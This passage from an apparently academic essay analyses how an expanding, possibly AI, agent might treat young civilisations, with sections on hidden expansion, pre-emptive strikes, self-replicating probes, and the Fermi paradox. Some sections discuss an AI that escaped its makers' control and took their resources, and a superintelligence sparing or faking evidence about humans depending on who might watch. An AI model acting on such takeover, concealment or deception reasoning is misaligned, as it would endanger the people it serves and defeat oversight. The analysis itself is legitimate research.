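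The model gives their conclusion some support. The agent in the first row of the table ignores its rival at a discount rate of 10⁻⁶. If it starts to live 10,000 times more slowly and still discounts by the years it experiences, *h* rises to 10⁻⁴ and *k* to 10⁻⁶ per experienced year. Ignoring the rival is then worth about 9,900, policing 495,000 and striking 980,000. Striking is now by far the best course, though neither the agent's values nor the rival has changed. The same would apply to an agent that slept through the wait for a colder universe, or one that thought slowly to stay a single mind. However, only agents that travel in fast ships would face the danger from floating objects.

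### Expanding without being noticed

Rivals can flee only if they know the agent is coming. In *Hidden universal expansion*, Armstrong imagines two spheres growing from the agent's home, one showing how far its ships have travelled and a larger one showing how far its light has. A civilisation between the two can see the expansion before the ships arrive. If the ships travel at 0.9 of light speed, a civilisation 900 light years away gets a hundred years' warning, which might be enough to build escape ships. Armstrong therefore suggests that the agent would put off visible engineering, such as swarms of solar collectors around stars, until it had surrounded every rival that might flee.

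Concealment helps an agent less the faster it expands, because its ships follow more closely behind its light. At half the speed of light, its ships have yet to reach 87.5 per cent of the volume that its light has reached. That share falls to 27 per cent at 0.9 of light speed and 3 per cent at 0.99.

Commenters on the post questioned whether the agent would need to hide at all. One suggested firing small self-replicating machines at every planet at close to light speed, so that the victims would never see them coming. Armstrong answered that the next civilisation along might see the destruction, and that it isn't clear an attack could be both fast and discreet. Another commenter asked why the agent would mind if the inhabitants left, since they would leave an undamaged planet behind. Armstrong answered that they might develop dangerous technology while fleeing, and that this danger is greater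 if interstellar war favours the defender.

The discussion also covered scorched earth, the threat to destroy one's own resources so that an invader gains nothing. A commenter argued that this would remove every rational reason for war, because it works against an opponent of any strength. Another pointed out that an invader who wants to prevent a future competitor would be happy to see the defenders destroy what they own. The threat can therefore deter an invader who wants resources, but not one who attacks out of fear of a future competitor. A third commenter asked what happens when a defender committed to scorched earth meets an attacker equally committed to extortion, and compared this to the game of chicken, in which each driver hopes the other will swerve.

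Vinding's quiet expansionists may never become visible. They let life arise in their territory and step in only when a civilisation might come to rival their power. Vinding suggests that they might want to learn from young civilisations or hide from stronger ones. Staying small in every system might also help a vast civilisation avoid internal conflict. Or advanced civilisations might leave most resources alone because a larger coalition would undo any grab, which is the same reason states don't seize international waters.

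This arrangement is policing with a high tolerance for newcomers, and it might not last. Vinding allows that quiet expansionists might stop new life from appearing once they met another expanding power, because they would then have less reason to hide and would need more resources. Nothing the young civilisations did would have caused this change.

### Sparing others from fear of someone stronger

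The possibility that unseen parties exist could also protect weaker parties, including the makers of an artificial superintelligence. *Game theory effect of potential alien civilizations on AI*, a forum post, proposes that this kind of strategic interdependence could align an AI with human interests without anyone imposing values or constraints on it.

1. A superintelligence can't rule out that someone older and stronger exists.
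2. The stronger party might one day learn how the superintelligence treated those weaker than itself.
3. It might refuse to trust, or might punish, an agent that had exterminated them.
4. Sparing them costs very little, and killing them can't be undone.

The superintelligence should therefore spare them, even if it does not care about them. Some decision theories add another reason, because an agent that expects similar agents to choose as it does may take its own mercy as evidence that stronger agents elsewhere will be merciful to it.

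Sparing inhabited systems could be reasonable for an expansionist agent. If it leaves one system in a thousand to its inhabitants, it gives up 0.1 per cent of its domain. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a stronger party would take half of that domain unless the agent spared the inhabitants, sparing them saves 0.5 per cent on average. The agent therefore gains overall, provided the inhabitants themselves add less than a 0.4 per cent chance of total loss.

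That proviso is serious, because humans might build a second superintelligence or side with a rival. A non-zero chance that a stronger party exists is also not enough to justify restraint, although the forum post treats any non-zero chance of hostile aliens as worth considering. Some observers might admire ruthlessness, and a civilisation that cared only about preventing suffering might object to an agent that let a suffering population grow. The agent needs a reason to think that merciful observers are more likely than these, or at least more powerful. One possible reason is that parties who want to cooperate have more use for evidence of restraint than parties who plan to attack anyway.

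Distant observers would also have to find out what happened. If the agent could fake evidence of a thriving population with fewer resources than it would need to keep one alive, observers would learn to ignore such evidence, and the agent would lose this incentive to keep the population alive. An agent could also meet the argument's condition by keeping a small population in miserable conditions, if nobody could check how they lived.

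The protection would probably weaken over time. A new superintelligence on one planet knows little about its surroundings and has good reason to be careful. After exploring a million systems and finding no one stronger, it would have less to fear, though Dam's premise that no agent can be certain it has found everyone would still hold. The makers' safety would then depend on how much weight the agent gave the remaining doubt.

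### Bargaining and trade

Peace can also bring gains that war would destroy. Korhonen appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose that in a year the agent can produce either 1,000 units of computing or 100 inventions, and the newcomers either 10 units of computing or 5 inventions. The agent gives up 10 units of computing for each invention it makes, while the newcomers give up only 2. If the agent trades 5 units of computing for each of the newcomers' inventions, both gain.

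Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, but not that it is better than conquest, because an agent that took the newcomers' star could use it for its own production. If the agent would be far more productive there, and could take the star safely, it would gain less by trading than by conquest. Korhonen replies that a single planet is a trivial prize for a civilisation that can live in space, so the risks of taking it outweigh the gain. This is persuasive for an agent with spare star systems, but less so for one that values each additional star as much as the last.

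Trade doesn't solve the commitment problem either, since newcomers who are content to trade today may prefer to fight when they are stronger. The agent might be the more trustworthy partner. Fearon notes that parties who meet in similar situations often enough can build reputations that make their words credible. An undying agent with fixed goals could keep its treaties for millions of years and point to earlier partners who were still alive. It would then have a reason to treat each new civilisation well, provided later ones could check the record.

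The newcomers have no such record to offer, but they could give up the means of breaking their word. They might let the agent's machines stay in their system and destroy any ship that tried to leave for another star. The restrictions would be much the same as if the agent policed them without their consent, but in return they would get knowledge, protection and a guarantee that they could keep their own star.

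## The comparison with cancer and infection

Unlike those newcomers, a tumour can't agree to terms. But people have compared growing populations with cancers since at least the 1950s, and self-copying machines with infections since the 1980s. Fast growth alone doesn't justify either comparison, because a healthy embryo grows faster than most tumours.

### What makes a growth a cancer

A human body has about thirty trillion cells, nearly all descended from one fertilised egg. Only eggs and sperm carry genes into the next generation, so evolution has favoured bodies whose other cells limit how much they multiply. Most of these cells divide only when they receive the right chemical signals, destroy themselves if badly damaged, and stop dividing after a few dozen rounds.

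A cancer begins when mutations free a cell from some of these limits. The cell's descendants inherit the mutations and add new ones, and the types that divide or survive best become more common. This is natural selection among the cells of one body, and it meets Godfrey-Smith's conditions for evolution. The tumour draws on the body's shared blood supply. It usually dies when the body does, and the traits that selection favoured are lost with it.

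An infection comes from outside the body, from a virus or bacterium whose separate lineage evolved by passing from host to host. Some kinds spread better by sparing the host. In a comment on Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), a biologist describes a virus that lies dormant in some of the bacteria it enters. Those bacteria make proteins that switch off any further viruses, so the virus always has somewhere to live. An invasive species, such as the muskrat in Europe, also comes from outside but has no host. It eats or competes with local species, which were never parts of one body.

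Some growths are both cancers and infections. A contagious tumour of dogs began thousands of years ago in the cells of a single animal and has passed from dog to dog ever since. It was a cancer for the first dog and has been an infection for all the others. An outpost that broke away from an expansionist agent would likewise be a cancer for the agent and an infection for any neighbours it reached.

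### Humanity as a cancer

In 1955 Alan Gregg, a physician at the Rockefeller Foundation, suggested in the journal *Science* that human population growth resembled the growth of a tumour. He remarked that tumours need food, but that feeding them has never cured one. He also compared city slums to the dead tissue inside a tumour.

Warren Hern, another physician, presented the comparison as a diagnosis in 1990. He listed four marks of a malignant growth: it grows rapidly and without control, it invades and destroys the tissue around it, it spreads to distant sites, and its cells lose the features that distinguished them. Hern found all four in humanity and named the species *Homo ecophagus*, the devourer of ecosystems, a name he also used as the title of a 2022 book. A letter writer had made the point more lightly in 1982, according to Science Frontiers. Responding to the debate about self-copying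 probes, the writer observed that man was a self-reproducing, energy-hungry machine with a taste for exploring, and had already invaded the Earth.

Population figures are probably the best evidence against the diagnosis. Growth peaked at about 2.1 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. An observer who extrapolated the 1965 rate would have expected more than 11 billion people by 2025, but there were about 8.2 billion. Growth slowed without outside suppression. Couples generally choose to have fewer children when fewer children die and more girls go to school, whereas a well-supplied tumour keeps growing.

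Critics also object that Earth's species are not organs with a common purpose, since they eat one another. They add that calling people a disease invites others to treat them as one. Hern accepted one large difference, which is that people can think and decide to stop. An agent that judged a young civilisation by its growth curve would miss this difference and might destroy the civilisation just before its growth slowed.

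### Sagan and Newman on runaway probes

The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that other civilisations, if they existed, would have filled the galaxy with self-replicating probes long ago. Sagan and Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that anyone intelligent enough to build such probes would see the danger and not build them.

1. Each copy makes further copies, so the number grows exponentially. By Sagan and Newman's reckoning, which *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports, one probe could convert the entire mass of the galaxy into copies of itself within two million years.
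2. The builders could program the probes to stop, but a copying error might remove that limit or even turn the probes against the builders' home world.
3. The copies would spread everywhere, so they would endanger the builders and everyone else.
4. A prudent civilisation would therefore not send out self-replicating probes, and would severely restrict any that it used at home.
5. It would also try to destroy any that others had released, because no civilisation would be safe from them.

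Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, mentions one means of destruction that Sagan and Newman suggested: machines that prey on other self-replicating probes.

Tipler and his critics differed mainly over when the doubling would stop. Thirty-seven doublings would produce one probe for each star in the galaxy. If each probe weighs a thousand tonnes, about eighty more doublings would match the mass of all those stars. Centauri Dreams notes that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher replication rate than Tipler did. They also had to assume that probes could use almost any kind of matter, but most of the matter in stars is hydrogen and helium, which would be hard to build with.

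Later writers have described this danger in medical terms. Centauri Dreams calls the probes "viral-like", and *Cosmological thinking* calls the project "infectious". The phrase "technological cancer" comes from Keith Wiley's summary in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. Separately, the physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in 1964 of a "cancer of purposeless technological exploitation" that astronomers ought to be able to see, and Robert Freitas wrote in 1983 of "cancer-like" technology. In each case, the cancer or infection is whatever is expanding.

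Sagan and Newman's argument applies to any civilisation that could lose its home to runaway machines, whether or not it has descendants. Its targets are machines that can't stop, and a young civilisation is a target only if it might launch some. That risk is the reason for the launch bans that Sandberg and colleagues describe. *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) extends the ban to colonists. It describes a hypothetical galactic network of probes that enforces a rule as short as "you move—you die", to protect the galaxy from any "runaway virus-like infestation".

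Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, thinks the probes are too useful for every civilisation to refrain from building them. They could scout ahead of migrants, secure a first-mover advantage, and insure a species against disaster at home. The only reason he sees not to send them is indifference to new information, which every civilisation would have to share. Fear is another possible reason, but he thinks the benefits outweigh it. Fear has also often failed to prevent dangerous inventions. A commenter on Centauri Dreams pointed out that nuclear weapons are suicidal too, and that humans built tens of thousands of them. Whether anyone can build the probes soon is a separate dispute. Ellery thinks they are imminent, while Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, is sceptical.

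If some civilisations won't refrain, others would have to hunt the probes down. Kipping cites the simulations in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* as evidence that predators would not greatly reduce the number of probes. But the simulated predators arise by mutation among the probes. Purpose-built hunters already stationed in every system might do much better.

### Designing copies that stay under control

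Tipler conceded that mutations were dangerous but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan against them. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. A machine calculates this number from a copy to test whether the copy matches the original, and a probe that failed the test would never start working.

Wiley also compares the probes with cells. Filling the galaxy takes roughly a hundred billion replications. A human body goes through about ten thousand trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people still never get a malignant tumour. Wiley concludes that even without good engineering, a galaxy of probes should have about one hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

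This estimate covers filling the galaxy but not holding it. If an agent has a hundred billion machines and replaces each one every 10,000 years, in a billion years it will make as many copies as a human body makes cells in a lifetime. By Wiley's reasoning, it will then have run the same risk. An agent that intends to live for trillions of years therefore needs the better engineering. Ellery also considers only the filling stage when he argues that probes would have little time to evolve, because they could fill the galaxy in 24 generations if each made two copies per generation. An undying agent would have to keep replacing its machines for far more generations afterwards.

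Ellery's main proposal, in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), is to limit the number of generations. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* explains how this would work. Human chromosomes end in protective caps called telomeres, which shorten whenever a cell divides. After forty to sixty divisions, the cell can no longer divide. Ellery would give each machine's memory a similar tail of blank memory cells. The copying device would start one position further along each time, so each generation would lose one blank cell. Once the tail was gone, copying would begin to destroy the machine's instructions. If every probe made two copies and then stopped, a tail of nine cells would allow 1,022 descendants, about enough for the thousand-star domain.

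The counter limits the length of a line of descent but not the number of copies one machine can make, so the designers would need another limit for that. A mutation might also disable the counter. Most human cancers escape the biological version by switching on an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. In *The prospect of von neumann probes*, Ellery says that his study examines how cancers get round the limit, and that designers still have to work out further layers of protection. He suggests, for example, a virus-like routine that would corrupt the production of new neural networks.

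Ellery told Universe Today that he wasn't convinced runaway replication was realistic, and that machines could spread like a virus "but only so far as there are resources available". That limit would do little to reassure an agent that owned those resources, because the machines could still consume them.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, by Sergey Ivliev, agrees with Sagan and Newman about the danger but not about the likely response. Ivliev expects a strategic artificial intelligence to see uncontrolled copying as a major risk, and so permit only slow replication that it can audit. In his example, a civilisation sends one probe to each of about 10,000 systems within 100 light years, launching roughly one a year. If each successful probe makes two or three more, there are between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. The civilisation keeps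 the authority to shut down any of them.

Ivliev calls this "bounded growth, not infectious replication", but the arithmetic is the same for both. Ten or eleven generations of tripling turn 10,000 probes into a billion, and another ten would produce tens of trillions. The growth is bounded only if somebody stops it. If a probe is 100 light years away, a report of trouble and the order to shut down take a total of 200 years to travel, and a damaged probe might not carry out the order. The audits would therefore have to be done locally, by a machine that would have to be trusted.

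### Whose body the cosmos is

The comparison with cancer works only if the agent's domain is a body and the newcomers are part of it. The young civilisation in the thousand-star domain evolved from life on its own planet, shares no ancestor with the agent, and was never bound by shared limits that it could now escape. An agent could insist that the whole cosmos is its body, but this already assumes that it owns the newcomers' star, so the comparison can't justify that ownership.

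The agent would have a better case if it had looked after the region for a hundred million years and the newcomers had evolved there only because it left their planet alone. Even then, they would be more like gut bacteria than a tumour. The human body holds about as many bacterial cells as human ones, and the immune system generally tolerates gut bacteria as long as they stay in the gut. A civilisation confined to its own star would be in much the same position.

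Invasive species are the best of the biological comparisons, but the agent is the invader, because it came from elsewhere and the newcomers are native. Hern's four marks of cancer also fit the agent rather well. It grows without limit, displaces what it finds, spreads to distant sites, and fills different places with identical outposts, making them alike. If the agent is an artificial intelligence that escaped its makers' control and took the resources they lived on, it also resembles a tumour in having started inside what it harmed, the civilisation that built it. Unlike a tumour, it does not keep evolving, provided its copies stay faithful.

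Kipping's model of cosmic "infection" applies equally to expanders with and without descendants. A galaxy becomes infected when something spreads to it and permanently stops it from producing observers. Kipping uses the word only in a mathematical sense, not as a biological analogy. An undying agent that consumed every galaxy it reached would count as an infection, as would a swarm of competing colonists.

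Even if newcomers were a cancer, the agent shouldn't necessarily kill as many of them as possible. Heavy doses of a cancer drug can kill the sensitive cells and leave the resistant ones without competitors. Some oncologists therefore limit treatment to keep enough sensitive cells alive to compete with the resistant ones. Similarly, if an agent attacked every young civilisation it noticed, the survivors would be those good at hiding or fleeing.

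### The agent's own copies

The agent's own outposts fit the description of a cancer much more closely. They come from the agent, run on its resources, and are supposed to obey common limits. An outpost that changes its goals and builds others like itself has all the elements of a cancer.

Founders might well worry that colonies beyond their control will attack them. Drake (1985), the astronomer behind the Drake equation, lists this fear among the possible answers to the Fermi question. He finds much in human history to support it but doesn't know whether the same would hold across the galaxy. He prefers the explanation that travel between stars takes far too much energy.

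In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a ban on distant colonies because independent colonies could outcompete industries at home and would lower the status of the people in charge, as well as because of war and value drift. A commenter asked why a governor and garrison 25 light years away should keep obeying, when replacements and supplies would take generations to arrive. A single agent has no officials with status to lose and no industries to protect from one another, so its main danger remains value drift.

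Wiley proposes that we dismiss the cancer scenario for intelligent probes if we can't imagine it happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy. But we can easily imagine it, because wise people often disagree and settlers have often broken with the countries that sent them. Wiley is right that more intelligence would make a probe better at noticing a defective copy, but it would also make the probe better at reaching its own conclusions about what to do. To the agent that sent it, a probe that reaches its own conclusions is an independent successor, even if its original code is intact.

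Walton argues in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that expansion makes divergence unavoidable. Even an artificial intelligence that copied itself perfectly could not share information faster than light, so its distant parts would know different things. They would also have to adapt to local materials and energy sources to build copies. Walton expects the result to be a branching tree of machine life, with natural selection among the branches, so an AI determined not to evolve would have to avoid expanding.

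An agent's parts can differ without evolving. A liver cell and a brain cell carry the same genes but differ greatly, and neither is a cancer. The agent's parts evolve only if they also pass on their differences. For example, an outpost that learns where the local iron is will differ from every other outpost. If it builds its successor from a protected master copy and passes on the map of the iron only as data, the successor starts with the original goals. Whether the agent's parts evolve therefore depends largely on whether each machine uses the master copy or itself as the template for its successor.

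### How far error correction can go

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, explains that a civilisation could keep a master copy intact by storing the same information in many places, regularly comparing the copies, and repairing any that differed. Ellery gives the example of the Golay code, which adds 11 check bits to every 12 bits of data and can correct up to three errors in each 23-bit block.

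Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between yearly checks. A block fails if it has four or more errors, which would happen about once in 10²⁰ checks. A mind of 10¹⁵ bits would then have an uncorrected error about every 1.4 million years. If the machine kept three such copies and used the majority value, the wait would rise to about 5 × 10²⁵ years. Random copying errors are therefore manageable for an agent with enough storage.

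The calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that the checking machinery works. Like Forethought's identical overseers, the copies would share any flaw in the original design, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The agent could also come to interpret intact goals differently as it learned more about the world. To address this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing complete minds as well as written instructions. When a question arose, the civilisation could restart these minds from their original state and ask them what the goals required. Their answer might still depend on how somebody presented the question.

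Ellery would avoid the problem by storing a probe's control system in read-only form, which would prevent learning and therefore uncontrolled behaviour. But this conflicts with Ellery's claim in the same paper that a probe must adapt to unfamiliar star systems, and that this implies a capacity to learn or evolve. A probe that mines asteroids could perhaps manage with fixed programs, but one that has to judge whether a young civilisation is dangerous could not.

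### Probes that prey on their own kind

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, model what might happen if the controls failed. They suppose that a mutation stops some probes from recognising the others as their own kind, so that they consume them as raw material. Let *x* be the number of original probes and *y* the number of mutants. Their equations are

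d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* − *γy* + *Ay* + *Bx*.

The original probes multiply at rate *α*. Mutants consume them at rate *βxy*, which depends on how often the two kinds meet, and gain *δxy* from doing so. Mutants break down at rate *γ*. A small fraction *B* of the originals turn into mutants in each unit of time. The crucial term, *Ay*, represents mutants that build copies from ordinary asteroids.

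Without *A* and *B*, these are the standard Lotka-Volterra equations for predators and prey, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* used essentially that version, with migration between stars added. Chen and colleagues object that a mutant probe without prey can still survive by mining, whereas foxes starve without rabbits.

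With the mining term included, and with *A* greater than *γ*, the populations can't settle into a balance. The number of originals stays constant only if there are none or if *y* equals (*α* − *B*)/*β*. If *y* has that value, the second equation balances only for a negative number of originals, which is impossible. The state with no probes is unstable, because a few probes of either kind will multiply. The mutants therefore keep growing in number, and once they exceed (*α* − *B*)/*β*, the originals decline towards extinction.

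In one example, *α* is 1, *β* is 0.5, *γ* is 0.2, *δ* is 0.1, *B* is 0.01 and *A* is 0.95. The originals decline once *y* exceeds 1.98. After they have gone, the mutants multiply at a rate of 0.75, not far below the originals' rate of 1 when alone. The same happens if *B* is zero and the mutation occurs only once. Chen and colleagues conclude that predation can't explain the absence of probes, because the mutants spread in place of the originals.

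They also advise designers against an apparently sensible safeguard, a "kill code" that shuts a probe down when it no longer recognises its relatives. They compare this to the self-destruction of damaged cells, which can lead to cancer when it fails. But linking recognition to foraging makes it more likely that a single mutation will affect both and produce mutants that can eat only the original probes. In that case *A* is zero, and the populations either cycle or settle at fixed numbers. Chen and colleagues regard this as a failure because the probes stop multiplying exponentially.

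The advice suits designers who want as many probes as possible and don't mind whose goals the probes have. An agent that wanted to remain one agent would see it differently, because its own probes die out and the mutants take over the galaxy if the mutants can mine. If the mutants depend on the originals, the spread stalls but some of the originals survive.

The model leaves out space, so every mutant can reach every original. Wiley points out that original probes move outwards at full speed, so mutants can hardly catch them between the stars. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* makes the same point about predators with the same top speed as their prey. Originals could therefore survive at the frontier while mutants took over behind them. A programme of exploration could still succeed this way, but an agent that wanted to keep its territory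 would lose what lay behind the frontier.

### A cosmic immune system

A body limits cancers and infections partly through its immune system. *Anthropics and a cosmic immune system*, the forum post about galaxy-sized creatures with dark-matter antibodies, proposes that something similar already protects the cosmos from small life like humanity. One commenter who developed the idea called civilisations "a kind of cosmological cancer".

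Most of the other readers were unconvinced. Some objected that the post singled out one exotic possibility without any evidence for it. Others asked how such creatures could have evolved. A creature 100,000 light years across can't act as a whole in less than 100,000 years. Large creatures could evolve defences against small life only if many died of it while better-defended ones reproduced, and the universe seems too young for that. Small life also evolves much faster, so it would probably have taken over galaxies before any immune system existed.

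The objection about evolution applies to non-reproducing agents in general. Immune systems evolved because animals with better ones left more offspring. An agent without offspring can't evolve an immune system this way, so it has to design one, and it may get few chances to learn from mistakes.

The defences would have to act locally. Nautilus compares a cosmic government trying to keep the peace to police who arrive three weeks after a robbery. But local guards are also copies that might change, just as leukaemias begin in the tissue that produces immune cells. Guards posted to catch rebellious outposts would also be the first to meet any newcomers. An agent might therefore end up suppressing other life, with little extra effort, using defences it had built out of fear of its own copies.

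Newcomers could also cause the kind of failure that the agent fears most, much as infections cause roughly one in eight human cancers. A young civilisation might corrupt an outpost's software or persuade the outpost to adopt different goals. This possibility is a reconstruction and doesn't come from the literature on probes. It gives a non-reproducing agent a reason to keep newcomers away from its machines, even if the newcomers never leave their own star. A civilisation with independent descendants would have less to fear, because it already lives with branches whose goals change.

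## What astronomical observation can show

An agent that had guarded its machines against newcomers for a billion years might have left traces on Earth or in the sky. We can be fairly sure that life on Earth has lasted for more than three billion years and that astronomers have not confirmed any large-scale engineering beyond the Solar System. How strongly these facts count against the existence of a hostile agent depends on what would make it act.

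| What the agent does | What would have happened to Earth if the agent had arrived long ago | What astronomers should see elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys all life | Life would have ended when the agent arrived | Lifeless planets, even where conditions suit life |
| Destroys technological life | Nothing, until humans built technology that it could detect | Silence, and perhaps planets with life but no technology |
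| Acts only when a civilisation starts to spread | Nothing yet | No spreading civilisation except the agent itself, if it is visible |
| Consumes matter without noticing life, as in Berezin's proposal | The agent would have dismantled the planet or taken its sunlight | Missing starlight and a glow of waste heat |

### The argument from absence

Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that the Milky Way contains no other spacefaring civilisation. Their reasoning, now called the Hart-Tipler argument, is roughly as follows.

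1. If technological civilisations were common, some in the Milky Way would be many millions of years older than humanity.
2. At least one of them would have sent out colonists or self-replicating probes.
3. The expansion would have filled the galaxy by now. Hart's estimates for ships at a tenth of light speed, as Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) reports them, run from 650,000 to two million years.
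4. The results would be obvious on Earth or nearby.
5. Nothing of the kind is here, which Hart called "Fact A".

Therefore no such civilisation has arisen.

Hart considered four kinds of objection to this conclusion. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) lists them as technical, sociological, temporal and observational. Travel might be too difficult, aliens might not want to come, they might not have had time, or they might have come without our noticing. Hart found none of these satisfactory, but acknowledged that he had treated them only briefly.

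Explaining the absence by assuming that no advanced species wants to travel would repeat the monocultural fallacy. An exception could even arise by accident. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, imagines that most advanced species are like monks who have given up worldly gain. One of them could still carelessly build an artificial intelligence that might then expand to serve whatever goal it had.

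The argument is weakest at step 4, the assumption that an expander acts visibly or acts here. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts that probes from old civilisations should have arrived already, but suggests they might be hard to notice. A silent machine a few metres across could easily go unnoticed on an asteroid, since astronomers have never surveyed the asteroid belt for objects that small.

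The inference is weaker still if an agent polices its territory. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* describes a dominant galactic culture that treats Tipler's probes as hostile competitors and destroys them. Nobody in that galaxy would see runaway probes, so their absence isn't evidence against such a culture. Later writers replaced Fact A with the "Great Silence", the lack of any detected signal. This extends the argument from Earth to the whole sky, but it still applies only to agents that broadcast or build conspicuously.

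### Why survivors always find that they survived

Earth's long fossil record does not rule out something nearby that destroys life, because of an observer selection effect. Suppose that an agent sterilises 99 of every 100 regions of space, and that life in the remaining region eventually produces astronomers. Every astronomer then lives in an unsterilised region and finds an unbroken fossil record, exactly as they would if the agent didn't exist.

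Survivors can therefore greatly underestimate a danger. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) measures the error with an "anthropic overconfidence parameter", the ratio of a catastrophe's true probability to the probability survivors would infer from their own past. Suppose, for example, that sterilising machines visit half of all living planets and kill everything on 99 per cent of those. Out of 200 planets, the machines miss 100 and one survives a visit, so only one of the 101 surviving planets has a record of an attack. The inhabitants of these planets would put the risk of a visit at about 1 per cent, when it was really 50 per cent, so the parameter is about 50.

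Philosophers disagree about whether the number of observers matters too. With the agent, one region in every hundred is inhabited, and without it all hundred are. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample from the observers who actually exist. All of them live in safe regions in either case, so our survival favours neither theory. Under the self-indication assumption, a theory becomes more probable in proportion to how many observers like us it contains, so our existence favours the safe universe by a hundred to one. There is no agreed way to choose between these assumptions.

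*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) avoids some of this difficulty by considering when Earth formed. The catastrophes it lists include annihilation by hostile robots that colonise space. If something sterilised each region about once every billion years, a region would have only a 2 per cent chance of lasting an extra four billion years, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. But Earth formed rather late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this, Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that the average time between sterilisations is more than 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and more than 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence.

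This is evidence against agents that destroy all life, or consume every planet they reach, at a high and steady rate. But the method works only for dangers unrelated to what humans do, so it doesn't cover an agent that attacks in response to technology or a launch. The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful for expansionist agents, because there may have been none in the universe's first few billion years and many since.

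Finding life around other stars would be of limited help. A wave of machines that sterilised a planet fifty light years away would soon have reached Earth too, so that planet's survival is hardly independent of ours. Better evidence would come from places so distant that their destruction could not yet have affected us. Astronomers would have to look for missing starlight there, since they can't look for microbes at that distance.

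### The grabby aliens model

Hanson and colleagues also reason from humanity's place in time, but they infer that expansionist civilisations already control much of the universe. Their model of "grabby" aliens depends on the idea of hard steps, which the physicist Brandon Carter applied to the evolution of intelligence in 1983. If life must complete *n* steps within a time *T*, and each step would usually take much longer than *T*, the chance of completing them all is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation.

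About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about two thousand times as long. If planets around those stars are habitable, nearly all civilisations should arise in the distant future, which makes humanity surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that finds an empty sky must have arisen before they arrived.

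The model has three parameters, which Hanson and colleagues estimate from different observations.

- The power *n* sets how steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation rises with time. Life appeared on Earth after about 0.4 billion years, and Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion. If the hard steps divided Earth's habitable period evenly, the first interval would suggest about twelve steps and the remaining one about four. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and treat three to twelve as plausible.
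- A time constant sets how often grabby civilisations arise. To estimate it, Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity might become grabby within ten million years, so that the present date is like a random draw from the dates when such civilisations begin. They argue that this works even if humanity never expands, just as a traveller could estimate a planet's gravity from how high it seemed possible to jump, without actually jumping.
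- The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky. Volumes that aliens controlled would usually look much larger than the full Moon. If aliens expanded slowly, we would probably see some of these volumes. If they expand at close to light speed, few observers ever see them coming. Hanson and colleagues therefore infer a speed above half that of light.

On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one 200 million to two billion years from now.

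Tegmark and Bostrom treat Earth as late because it is younger than most of the habitable planets that have formed so far. This is compatible with Hanson and colleagues treating humanity as early, because they compare it with all the civilisations that long-lived stars might eventually produce. The argument for a deadline relies on this second comparison, so it depends much more on guesses about the future than Tegmark and Bostrom's claim does.

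Hanson and colleagues assume that no grabby civilisation begins inside another's volume, but this need not imply deliberate suppression. They allow that other civilisations could be born there, and exclude them by definition because those civilisations would see that someone else had already altered their surroundings, whereas humanity sees no such alteration.

Owners could therefore satisfy the assumption without hostility, just by using their territory. They would satisfy it if they turned every suitable planet into machinery before intelligent life could evolve there, or if they raised young civilisations kindly under an obviously artificial sky. The model assumes that no owner hides, so we can't use its results to test for hidden owners.

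Kipping notes that critics have forcefully challenged the hard-steps model. If the evolution of intelligence didn't depend on hard steps, humanity might not be especially early, and we would lose the main reason to believe in the deadline. Hanson and colleagues accept that controlled volumes might look only slightly different from empty ones. In that case, we could not infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky, but astronomers might find faint circular borders between the two kinds of region.

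### How a nearly full universe can look empty

*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015), which Hanson and colleagues build on, treats expanding civilisations much as physicists treat bubbles of steam in boiling water. The civilisations start at random places, grow at a constant speed and merge until they fill the available space. In the default example, probes travel at half the speed of light and start to change matter visibly 100 million years after they arrive. The example also assumes that one expanding civilisation appears every billion years in a volume of 100 cubes, each a billion light years on a side.

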